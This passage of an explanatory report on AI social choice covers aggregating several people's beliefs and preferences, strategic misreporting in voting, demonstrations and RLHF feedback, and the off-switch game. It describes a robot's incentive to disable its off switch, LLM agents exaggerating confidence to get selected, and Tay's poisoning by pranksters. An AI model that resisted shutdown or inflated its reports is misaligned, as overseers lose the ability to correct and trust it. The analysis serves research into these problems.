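Filan replied that people already trade with others who know more than they do, and that markets remain stable. Someone who knows little about individual companies can also buy a fund that holds the whole market. Critch answered that the Occupy Wall Street protests were a revolt against such a system, in which institutions that can afford better predictions keep gaining resources.

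The comparison also fails because an investor can choose how much to stake, whereas the formula fixes the stake. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, a forum post, describes each person as betting their entire weight, divided among the possible observations in proportion to their beliefs. Alice puts 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green, and Bob does the opposite. If the cake is red, those who bet on red share the whole pot in proportion to their bets, so Alice gets 0.9 and Bob gets 0.1. Betting this way is equivalent to following the Kelly criterion, a well-known rule for how much of one's money to bet.

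The post adds that weight is an odd thing to bet because, unlike extra money, a little extra weight often makes no difference until there is enough to change the robot's decision.

### Misstated beliefs

Tipping points give people a reason to lie about their beliefs. The cake example shows that the method does not always prevent cheating, although one of the NIPS reviewers thought it would, because people gain weight in the decision by supplying an accurate model of the world.

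Suppose Bob agrees with Alice that the cake is 90 per cent likely to be red. If he says so, their weights stay equal, the robot splits the cake, and Bob gets 20. If he instead reports 70 per cent, a red cake changes the ratio of Alice's weight to his to 9 to 7, which is close enough to equal that the robot still splits the cake. A green cake changes the ratio to 1 to 3, so Bob gets the whole cake. Bob now expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 by his true beliefs, while Alice expects 18. His false report lowers his weight when the cake is red, but not enough to affect his share.

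Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem. People might also exaggerate how good their fallback is, or how much the robot's decisions affect them. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) describes a theorem by Bahel and Sprumont about rules that combine both beliefs and tastes. If such a rule respects unanimity and never rewards misreporting, one person must dictate the outcome in each state, though that person may differ from state to state.

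Two of the reviewers noted that even honest people may be unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the formula. The robot would then have to infer each person's probabilities as well as their utilities.

### Disagreement that survives discussion

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, know that they both know them, and so on, and that neither wants to change their mind as a result. Otherwise, they should talk before they bet. For example, if Bob is sure the cake is green because he saw the baker colouring the icing, Alice would do better to ask him about it than to bet against him.

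Filan asked whether rational people could disagree in this way. The game theorist Robert Aumann had proved that people who start from the same prior cannot disagree once their current opinions are common knowledge. Critch replied that real people don't share a prior, since they differ in their genes, culture and education. He also doubted that people often have common knowledge of a disagreement. He said that when two people seem stuck, a longer conversation usually reveals a misunderstanding or a difference in information.

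That second reply supports the idea that people can reasonably disagree, but it also undermines his own theorem, which assumes the disagreement is common knowledge. Critch and his co-authors present this assumption as a limitation, and Critch told Filan that information sharing was "completely missing from the paper". In 2017 he had suggested letting people trade information for weight. Bob might tell Alice what he saw at the bakery in return for a larger say in what the robot does. Neither has to be cheated, but Alice must judge how valuable the information is before she hears it.

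The formula also assumes that people change their minds only by applying Bayes' rule to what the robot observes. Critch pointed out that real people change their minds simply by thinking. If Bob realises a week after signing that his reasoning about cakes was poor, the robot will still use his original forecast.

### Bets that are worse for both people

The cake bet is a clear case of spurious unanimity, and it fails the test that Gilboa and colleagues proposed for separating bets from useful trades. Alice gains from the bet only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so no single probability would make both of them gain from it.

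The bet is also wasteful. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) prove in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* that, in a model of trade, if two people have different beliefs, an allocation that is Pareto optimal by those beliefs is not Pareto optimal under the true distribution, whatever that is. For example, suppose the true probability of red is 90 per cent, as Alice thinks. The bet is then worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. A robot that ignored the colour, split the cake one time in five and otherwise gave it all to Alice would provide 28 and 4, so even Alice, whose forecast is perfect, would do better without the bet. Some lottery that ignores the colour is better for both at every probability of red except 0 and 1.

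Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) turn this kind of observation into a test that doesn't require anyone to decide whose belief is correct. They call an allocation inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the people's beliefs. The cake bet is inefficient by this test because a better lottery exists for every probability of red between 10 and 90 per cent.

The formula uses only Alice's and Bob's beliefs, so the robot would still offer them the bet even if it had good evidence that the cake was green. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that this result is bad for the group when the robot knows more than its humans, and recommends trying to bring their probabilities together first.

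Blume and colleagues argue for restricting such bets in financial markets, for instance with borrowing limits or transaction costs. In their model, if people are equally patient, an allocation that is optimal under the true distribution never lets anyone's consumption shrink towards zero. The designers of a shared robot could similarly set a minimum weight for each person. That would limit how much Bob could lose through bad forecasts, but the robot would have to refuse some bets that both people want.

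Alice and Bob could still say that the bet is theirs to make, as Ana and Ben did about the shed. But their consent justifies a bet over one cake better than it justifies a policy that runs for years, because few people could foresee how quickly repeated small losses would reduce their influence.

### Later work and unequal patience

In 2020 Critch told Filan that a few researchers in separate groups were interested in the theorem, but that there had not been much follow-up work. Some later papers cite it mainly for its negative half. For example, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Critch and Russell for the point that Harsanyi's theorem requires common beliefs. Recent papers on the impossibility results, including *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* and a paper by Nakamura, study ranges or degrees of belief instead of shifting weights.

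Pitis found that fixed weights also fail when people agree about the facts but differ in patience. In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. Each day of delay halves the value of play but reduces the value of work by only a tenth. The agent adds the two totals.

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
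| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent uses the same weights tomorrow, it will face the same choice, put off work again, and end up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that no fixed-weight rule that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions can avoid such reversals for every combination of preferences.

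The agent can keep to its plan if the weights change over time. After one day, it multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent chooses to work.

If Bob is as impatient as the player and Alice is as patient as the worker, the same remedy multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.8 each day. After ten days, the ratio is more than 350 times as large, even if Bob has predicted everything correctly. Pitis therefore also considers rules that are somewhat less consistent over time but treat different generations more fairly.

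## Humans who misreport or exaggerate their preferences

Ana, Ben and Cleo want the flat at 18, 20 and 23 degrees. If the robot sets the thermostat to the mean of their requests, honest requests give about 20.3 degrees. Cleo can raise the mean to the 23 degrees she wants by asking for 31. She gets 31 by tripling her preferred temperature and subtracting the other two requests (3 × 23 − 18 − 20).

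The others can misreport their preferences too. If the thermostat accepts requests from 0 to 35 degrees, the housemates stop changing their requests once Ana asks for 0, Ben for 25 and Cleo for 35. The mean is then 20 degrees, and none of the three has requested the temperature they actually want.

A robot that uses the median, the middle of the three requests, sets 20 degrees straight away. Cleo's request for 31 changes nothing, because 20 is still in the middle. She could move the median only by asking for less than 20, which would make the flat colder. Ana could move it only by asking for more than 20, which would make the flat warmer. Ben already has his favourite temperature. The median gives the same temperature that the mean gave after everyone had lied. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh describe a more general result, the revelation principle. Roughly, if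 people reach a good outcome by acting strategically under one set of rules, another set of rules produces the same outcome when they report honestly.

The median is safe from misreporting only if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Suppose Cleo likes 23 degrees best, 18 next and 20 least, because at 18 she can wear her favourite jumper. She can then do better by asking for 17, which makes 18 the median.

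Moulin (2017) proved in *One dimensional mechanism design* that, for a family of problems with single-peaked preferences, there are rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. One such problem is dividing a fixed amount that must all be used. Suppose the robot has to spend six hours on the housemates, and Ana wants one hour, Ben two and Cleo five. The robot can set a cap of three hours, so that Ana gets one, Ben two and Cleo three. If Cleo asks for more, she still gets three. If Ben asks for five, the cap falls to two and a half hours and he gets half an hour more than he wanted.

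### Gibbard's theorems

Preferences over dinners need not be single-peaked. Suppose the robot cooks the dish with the most votes and settles ties alphabetically. Ana votes for curry and Ben for pizza. Cleo likes soup best, pizza next and curry least. If she votes for soup, the three dishes tie and the robot makes curry. If she votes for pizza, the robot makes pizza, which she prefers to curry.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no reasonable voting rule can prevent lies about preferences. A mechanism is "straightforward" if each person always has a dominant strategy, one that serves them at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that if chance plays no role and at least three outcomes are possible, every straightforward mechanism is a dictatorship. Mark Satterthwaite proved the same for voting rules in 1975, a result now called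 the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With only two options, a majority vote is straightforward.

The proof for voting rules assumes that each dish wins under some set of votes. It shows that a rule that never rewards lying yields a ranking that satisfies Arrow's conditions.

1. Suppose Ana changes her reported ranking, nobody else does, and the winner changes from curry to soup. If her first ranking was honest, she must prefer curry to soup, or the change would be a profitable lie. If her second ranking was honest, she must prefer soup to curry, for the same reason. She can therefore change the winner from curry to soup only by moving soup above curry.
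2. If everyone puts curry first, curry wins. Some set of votes makes it win, and by step 1, moving it up those rankings cannot make it lose.
3. Now suppose everyone moves curry and soup to the top two places, keeping their own order between the two. One of them must win. If pizza won, it would still win after everyone put curry above soup, which contradicts step 2. By step 1, the winner depends only on how each person orders curry and soup.
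4. The robot can run this contest for every pair of dishes. The results form a ranking that respects unanimity and compares two dishes using only people's views of those two. Repeating the argument with three dishes at the top shows that the ranking is transitive. By Arrow's theorem, one person dictates it, and that person's favourite always wins.

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a single proof of both theorems. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in formal logic.

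Gibbard's version also covers mechanisms in which people do something other than vote, such as bid, converse or give demonstrations. If everyone has a dominant strategy for each ranking they might hold, the robot could ask for their rankings and play those strategies for them. That would be a voting rule under which honesty is always best, so the theorem applies to it and therefore to the original mechanism.

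Letting the robot choose partly at random helps only a little. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) proved that a straightforward mechanism with chance must be a random mixture of "unilateral" rules, under which only one person can influence the outcome, and "duple" rules, which restrict the outcome to a fixed pair of options. The robot could, for example, draw a housemate at random and cook that person's favourite, or draw two dishes at random and hold a majority vote between them.

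Drawing a housemate at random to choose the meal can be worse for everybody than a compromise. If Ana values curry, soup and pizza at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, each expects 0.3 from the draw but would get 0.4 from soup.

Conitzer and Walsh disagree with people who see little harm in strategic voting. They argue that a dish everyone likes can lose because nobody expects it to win, and nobody then learns from the votes how popular it was. People who know less about others' votes also vote less effectively. Finding a successful lie is easy for many common voting rules, including the one that Cleo exploited, despite the hope that it might be too hard to compute. For some other rules it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

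### When several humans teach one robot

In an assistance game with one human, the human and the robot receive the same reward, so misleading the robot would hurt the human too. Fickinger and colleagues point out that this shared interest disappears with several humans, because the robot maximises a welfare function of everybody's rewards while each human maximises only their own.

In their model, each of N humans has a private reward function Rᵢ and gives the robot one demonstration τᵢ, a sequence of actions in a finite world. A rule g turns all the demonstrations into the robot's behaviour, possibly with some randomness. The robot's designers want behaviour τ that maximises W(R₁(τ), …, R_N(τ)). Human i instead chooses a demonstration to maximise

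E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))],

where τ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's demonstrations. Because the possible demonstrations and behaviours are finite in number, Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies to g. The only straightforward ways to learn from demonstrations are mixtures of rules that let one human decide and rules that limit the robot to two behaviours. (The theorem covers demonstrations that are each a dominant choice for some range of reward functions.)

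Fickinger and colleagues then tested a common learning method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The method pools the demonstrations and finds a reward function under which the robot would encounter each feature of the world as often, on average, as the humans did. It is therefore vulnerable to the trick Cleo played with the thermostat. For example, Ana and Ben each show the robot how to spend an hour. Ana cooks for 20 minutes and cleans for 40, but Ben wants the robot to cook for 40 and clean for 20. If he demonstrates what he wants, the average is 30 minutes of each. If he instead cooks for 2 × 40 − 20 = 60 minutes, the average is the 40 minutes of cooking and 20 of cleaning that he wants.

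The test used a simulated grid of five squares by six, with three features and demonstrations of 40 steps. The second human valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first human valued only the first feature, the second human did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first human valued only the third feature, which the second did not care about, the second human did best with a misleading demonstration, which changed both the reward the robot learned and the path it took. In the December 2020 version of the paper, Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so computational difficulty does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

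One real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and a group of pranksters sent it many extreme messages. Within 24 hours, they had trained it to make racist comments.

### Pretending to be another type

A robot that updates type probabilities by Bayes' rule assumes it knows how each type behaves, but this assumption may be wrong once people know what the robot will infer. Suppose Ana is equally likely to be a tidy type, who gets a utility of 6.8 from a clean flat and 4 from dinner, or a mild type, who gets 6 and 5.5. Ben gets 5 from a clean flat and 7 from dinner. A robot that adds utilities should clean if Ana is the tidy type, since the total is 11.8 for cleaning and 11 for cooking. It should cook if she is the mild type, since the totals are then 11 and 12.5.

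If the tidy type tidies the living room with probability 0.9 and the mild type with probability 0.3, seeing Ana tidy raises the probability of the tidy type from 0.5 to 0.75. This is above the threshold of about 0.65, so the robot cleans. But the mild type also slightly prefers a clean flat, so she has a reason to tidy just to influence the robot. If she tidies as often as the tidy type does, the robot learns nothing from seeing Ana tidy, so its probability stays at 0.5 and it cooks. The tidy type then doesn't get the clean flat that the robot should have given her, because the mild type imitates her.

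The signal works again if tidying is unpleasant enough. The mild type gains 0.5 if the robot cleans and the tidy type gains 2.8. If half an hour of tidying lowers either type's utility by 1, only the tidy type will do it to persuade the robot. For the same reason, an offer to do 40 minutes of washing-up is good evidence of a strong preference only if the person may have to do it.

### Demonstrations with consequences

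Fickinger and colleagues propose a similar remedy for demonstrations. When people demonstrate by doing real work, they live with the results. Human i then maximises

β · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))],

where β is the importance of the demonstration's own results relative to what the robot does later. They call a mechanism "collegial" if the humans earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions.

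A large enough β makes honesty the best choice. Let γ be the smallest amount by which a person's best demonstration beats any worse one, and let M be the most that anyone can get from the robot's behaviour, with 0 as the least. A dishonest demonstration loses the person at least βγ and gains them at most M. If β is greater than M/γ, a person never benefits from lying, whatever the others do and however the robot learns. If all rewards are whole numbers, γ is at least 1, so any β greater than M is enough.

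The paper defines M and γ for single steps, but for a demonstration with many steps, the argument needs both to refer to totals over the whole task. Someone with two equally good demonstrations can also still choose between them based on how they would influence the robot. In the simulated grid, the second human became honest once β passed 100, and total welfare rose significantly.

Smaller stakes also help. Suppose three people vote on three dishes, the robot breaks ties at random, and each person's utilities sum to 1. Ana has a reason to lie only when Ben and Cleo split their votes between the two dishes that are not her favourite. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes that dish win. She therefore lies if her second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of one third of all possible utilities.

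If Ana votes by cooking the dish and eating it, and β is 1, honesty gives her the value of her favourite plus 1/3, while lying gives her twice the value of her second choice. Lying is now better for her only if twice the second value minus the first is more than 1/3. This holds for one ninth of utilities. Someone with values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 would lie in an ordinary vote but cook honestly, while someone with values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would lie in both. For any β, the same calculation gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β), so a β of 10 reduces it to 1/63. The share never reaches zero, because some people hardly care which of two dishes they eat.

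The robot can discourage lying by watching for longer. Suppose it takes the dish that each housemate cooks most often as their vote, and then makes one dinner for everybody. Cleo values soup at 0.5, pizza at 0.4 and curry at 0.1. If she pretends to like pizza best, the shared dinner will be pizza instead of curry, a gain of 0.3 for her. Over three evenings, she has to eat pizza instead of soup twice, losing only 0.2, so she lies. Over seven evenings, she has to do so four times, losing 0.4, so she is honest. In general, if nobody's utility exceeds C and everyone's favourite beats their second choice by more than ε, honesty is best when the robot watches for more than 2C/ε evenings, because a successful lie then takes at least half the evenings and loses the liar at least ε each time.

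Honest demonstrations may still show the robot only people's favourites. Fickinger and colleagues draw out the rest of each ranking by having the robot make a dish for someone only if that person has not chosen it before. This works if people would rather eat well sooner than later. After each round, the robot may also stop and draw a dish at random, using the same points as Boutilier's lottery: 1 for a first choice, ½ for a second and so on. The chance of stopping is set so that the robot completes all the rounds half the time.

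With m dishes, the mechanism's distortion is of order √(m log m), like that of Boutilier's lottery. Because everyone hands out the same number of points, drawing a dish in proportion to its points is the same as picking a person at random and then drawing from that person's list. The final draw is therefore a mixture of unilateral rules, which is compatible with Gibbard's theorem. The drawback is that luck plays a large part in what people eat.

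### Where this remedy fails

The stakes of the demonstration have to grow with the stakes of what the robot does afterward. If the robot goes on to make a hundred dinners instead of one, Cleo's possible gain rises from 0.3 to 30, and it would take about 600 evenings of watching to keep her honest. When a robot learns for a few days and then acts for years, people can gain a lot from a small lie.

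Many kinds of feedback have no consequences of this sort. Someone who clicks on the better of two chatbot answers doesn't have to live with the answer they chose. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been safe if it had read messages from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for offensive messages. But concern for their reputation at work can also stop people from expressing unpopular preferences they really hold. People also can't demonstrate, through a sacrifice of their own, what they want the robot to do to somebody else. If Ana wants the robot to stop Ben playing the drums, nothing she does in her own time has that result.

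High stakes also discourage useful teaching. In the paperclip example from the first section, the human made one paperclip and one staple instead of two paperclips. These items were worth 0.04 less to the human, but making them led the robot to do work worth 3.2 more. If the human cared more than 80 times as much about their own two items as about the robot's work, they would make two paperclips, and the robot would draw the wrong conclusion.

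### Payments

Economists often prevent lies by charging people for their influence on a decision. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, people report what each option is worth to them in money. The robot picks the option with the highest total value, and each person pays the amount by which their presence lowers the total for everyone else. Suppose Ana and Ben give these honest figures:

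| | Curry | Soup | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £8 | £6 | £0 |
| Ben | £0 | £4 | £5 |
| Total | £8 | £10 | £5 |

The robot makes soup. Without Ana, Ben would have had pizza, which is worth £5 to him, while soup is worth £4, so Ana pays the £1 difference. Without Ben, Ana would have had curry, which is worth £8 to her, while soup is worth £6, so Ben pays £2. After paying, Ana is £5 better off and Ben £2.

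If Ana claims that curry is worth £20, the robot makes curry, but she has to pay Ben's whole loss of £5 and ends up with only £3. If Ben claims that pizza is worth £12, he gets pizza and pays £8 for something worth £5 to him. The mechanism works because Ana's benefit after payment equals their combined benefit minus what Ben would have had without her, which she cannot affect. She therefore wants the robot to maximise the true total, which it does if she tells the truth.

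VCG avoids Gibbard's theorem by restricting the preferences people can have. It assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to a person however much money they have, and it treats a pound as equally important for everyone. A richer housemate can therefore outbid a poorer one who cares more.

The £3 also has to leave the household. If the robot shared it equally between them, Ana could gain by claiming that curry was worth £9.90. Soup would still win, but Ben's payment would rise to £3.90 and Ana would get half the increase. A related scheme, the expected-externality mechanism, can keep the money in the group, but honesty is then best only on average, given what each person expects the others to want. People can also defeat VCG by colluding. If Ana and Ben both say that soup is worth £100, they get soup and pay nothing.

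### Majorities and minorities

Groups can gain by misreporting even when no individual can exaggerate the strength of a preference. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied other researchers' proposal for self-driving cars. In an online study called the Moral Machine, millions of people had judged whom a car should save in an unavoidable accident. The proposal was to describe each person's judgments by a list of weights on features of the accident, then average the lists.

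Feffer and colleagues represent each person's list of feature weights as an arrow of length 1, whose direction shows how the person weighs the features. Their model has a majority and a minority, each with members who all agree. The share of disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. If 30 per cent of people are in the minority and the groups' arrows are at right angles, the minority wins about 26 per cent of disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, it wins about 13 per cent. The minority therefore gets less than its proportional share even when everyone is honest, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

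When the groups report strategically, the minority can do much worse. The majority can respond to any arrow the minority reports with one that leans the other way, bringing the average back to the majority's true preference. So the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome. With a 30 per cent minority, a stable outcome exists if the groups' true arrows are less than about 155 degrees apart. Beyond that, at least one group always has a reason to change its report. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the group sizes and the direction of the average.

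Taking the median weight for each feature removes an individual's reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. With the thermostat, too, if seven people want 18 degrees and three want 23, the median is 18, while the mean is 19.5. Drawing one person at random and using their weights is straightforward and gives the minority a 30 per cent chance of deciding. However, one stranger's views would then decide how every car behaves, which is hard to accept when lives are at stake.

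### Strategic feedback for language models

People whose comparisons train a language model can also gain by lying. As an earlier section explained, the usual method in effect ranks answers by their Borda count. Suppose six people in a house of ten rank curry first, soup second and pizza third, while the other four rank soup first, curry second and pizza third. Curry gets 16 points and soup 14. If those four pretend to prefer pizza to curry, curry falls to 12 points and soup wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that collecting feedback is itself a mechanism design problem, in which developers must choose incentives and sampling methods as well as a way to combine the answers.

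*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods built for people with different preferences are open to such lies. In one example, Ana cares only about an answer's first feature and Ben only about its second. The first answer scores ½ on both features, and the second scores ¾ on the first feature and 0 on the second. If both people are honest, the system picks the first answer, because its total is 1 and the second's is ¾. If Ana pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the first answer's total falls to ½ while the second's stays at ¾. The system then picks the second answer, and Ana gets ¾ instead of ½. In the worst case, a single liar can destroy almost all the value of the result.

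They also prove that with k people, any method that prevents such lies by making honesty always the best choice achieves, in the worst case, no more than about 1/k of the highest possible total utility. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite dish worth 1 to them, and all of them value soup at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing. Cooking soup gives a total of 9.9, but drawing a person at random and cooking their favourite gives only about 1.

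Their own method avoids this limit by restricting the problem. It estimates each person's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. The system must be able to vary each feature independently, as a cook can choose any amount of salt with any amount of chilli. A person's possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons they make.

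Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that the result approaches the highest total as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. That requires the median weight to be close to the mean, and the two can be far apart when preferences are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, 80 per cent of users lose 1 from including the information and 20 per cent gain 10. The mean is 1.2 but the median is −1, so a median rule would leave the information out however many people took part.

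Payments can also discourage misreporting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes versions of VCG for training language models, along with "peer prediction", which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Peer prediction needs no correct answer to check against, so it suits matters of opinion. It works best against carelessness, because someone who wants to change what the model does will still lie if the change is worth more to them than the payment. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

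People may increasingly leave such reports to AI agents, which can also exaggerate. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested language-model agents that reported how confident they were in their answers. When the system selected the most confident agents, the agents reported confidence that was on average 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they were asked neutrally. Almost 96 per cent of the agents that could get themselves selected by exaggerating did so. A scoring rule that penalised inaccurate confidence cut the average increase to 0.070, but about 52 per cent still exaggerated enough to be selected.

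### Changing who counts

Even if a rule makes honesty the best strategy for a fixed group, people can manipulate it by changing who is in the group. If Cleo invites two friends to move in who prefer 24 and 25 degrees, the median of the five honestly reported preferences becomes 23, her favourite.

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) argues that AI research has neglected this kind of manipulation. The behavior of a system that follows a society's values depends on who counts as a member and how the system measures and combines members' values. Designers can bias any of these, for example by counting only their allies, asking loaded questions or drawing group boundaries in their favor. Other people can manipulate the result after the system is in use. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone who holds rival values. A system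 that follows the values of everyone now alive would then adopt the killer's values, and might even give people a reason to kill.

Designers could fix the list of people in advance, so that Cleo's friends would not affect the thermostat. But that would also exclude a new housemate who is entitled to a say, and it would not stop people from changing what others want. Baum notes that some such changes are good, since teaching ethics also alters people's values. Designers therefore need a separate standard for which changes the system should accept. They cannot get it by having the system combine everyone's values, because the result would depend on whom the system already counts.

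## When the robot leaves the decision to a human

The robot can also propose a plan and let a human approve or reject it. If the robot serves one person who knows what they want, this is never worse than deciding on its own. If it serves two people, letting one of them decide can be worse than either acting without asking or doing nothing.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to do so, because it can't achieve the goal if it is switched off.

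In the game, the robot is considering an action worth u to a human. The human knows u, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. A rational human allows the action only when u is positive, so waiting is worth

E[max(u, 0)].

Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, because max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

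Suppose the robot serves only Ana and wants to throw out some boxes in the hall. Throwing them out is worth 10 to her if they are rubbish and −10 if she needs them. The robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they are rubbish and a 30 per cent chance that she needs them, so acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. Waiting for Ana to decide has an expected value of 7, because she would stop the robot if she needed the boxes.

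Waiting helps only because Ana's decision depends on u. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 2, which is less than acting. The robot must also be uncertain whether the boxes are rubbish. If it were sure they were, it would gain nothing by waiting, and any chance of Ana pressing the switch by mistake would be a reason to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. This human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Suppose the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that waiting is then optimal exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ = 2 and β = 1, the robot waits when it expects a gain of 1.5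 but acts when it expects a gain of 3.

Sometimes the robot should act without waiting for a human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. If designers try to make a robot safer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, it will defer more but be less useful to its human. This loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

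### Rational and irrational types

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) treats the human's rationality as part of their type. A rational type picks the better of the two options and an "anti-rational" type picks the worse. With only two options, every mistake means picking the worse one, so the probabilities of these two types can represent any pattern of mistakes.

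Let p be the probability that the action is good, G the average gain if it is, and L the average loss if it is bad. Let r₊ be the probability that the human is rational when the action is good, and r₋ the probability when it is bad. Waiting is worth

p · r₊ · G − (1 − p) · (1 − r₋) · L.

(This follows the paper's proof. The theorem as printed has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋.)

For the boxes, the formula gives waiting a value of 7r₊ − 3(1 − r₋). If both probabilities equal r, this is 10r − 3, which is more than the value of acting, 4, only if r is above 0.7. The kind of mistake Ana makes also matters, because the robot waits only if the losses she would prevent are larger than the gains she would block. If she allows every good action but stops only half of the bad ones, waiting is worth 5.5 and the robot waits. If she stops every bad action but also half of the good ones, waiting is worth 3.5 and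 the robot acts.

Benavoli and colleagues object that people who minimise their own utility are unrealistic, and that the robot in this model never learns what the human wants. In their version, the human first tells the robot which options they prefer. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot that kept only a best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty made similar decisions to one another, even when they used rough approximations. Benavoli and colleagues also show that if asking reduces utility at all, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even if the human is rational.

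### When the human and the robot know different things

So far, Ana has known exactly what the action is worth to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the robot knows which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

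| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human stops the code on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2. The expected result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the expected result rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best plan, then, the robot runs legacy code without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and wants the same thing it does.

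Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. If the robot knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the whole number, the best plan is for the robot to run one kind of code without asking, which raises the expected result from 1 to 4/3.

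Letting the robot communicate more can also make it defer less. Adding one possible message can change it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. But if it can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer. Designers who want a robot to defer should therefore let it explain its proposals in full, because a partial explanation may make it defer less.

Benavoli and colleagues accept that such differences undermine both the original guarantee and their own. They blame the assumption that a robot can form its own beliefs about the world and learn only the human's preferences. If their beliefs differ, the human and the robot may choose different actions even when their preferences match. They suggest studying the two as players with different utilities, but leave this to future work.

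They answer some other criticisms more fully. They respond to the criticism that Bayesian updating is too hard to compute by saying that approximations worked well in their simulations. They also respond to the criticism that expected utility theory describes people badly, saying that their robot learns how someone rates whole plans without separating that person's beliefs from their tastes. This is enough for one human, but a robot that aggregates the beliefs and tastes of several humans separately has to tell the two apart.

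Another criticism is that people may lie to the robot. Benavoli and colleagues reply that someone who shares the robot's goal has no reason to lie, but this argument covers only a single human. They leave the case of several humans to future work too.

### Which of two humans should decide

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also left "adding a second human" for later. The calculations below are this report's own extension of the game to Ana, Ben and a robot that adds their utilities.

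Suppose the robot could rearrange the living room. This is worth either 1 or −1 to Ana, with equal probability. Ben's tastes are the opposite of hers and he cares twice as much, so his utility is −2 times Ana's.

| | Total if Ana likes the change | Total if Ana dislikes it | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let Ana decide | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
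| Let Ben decide | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

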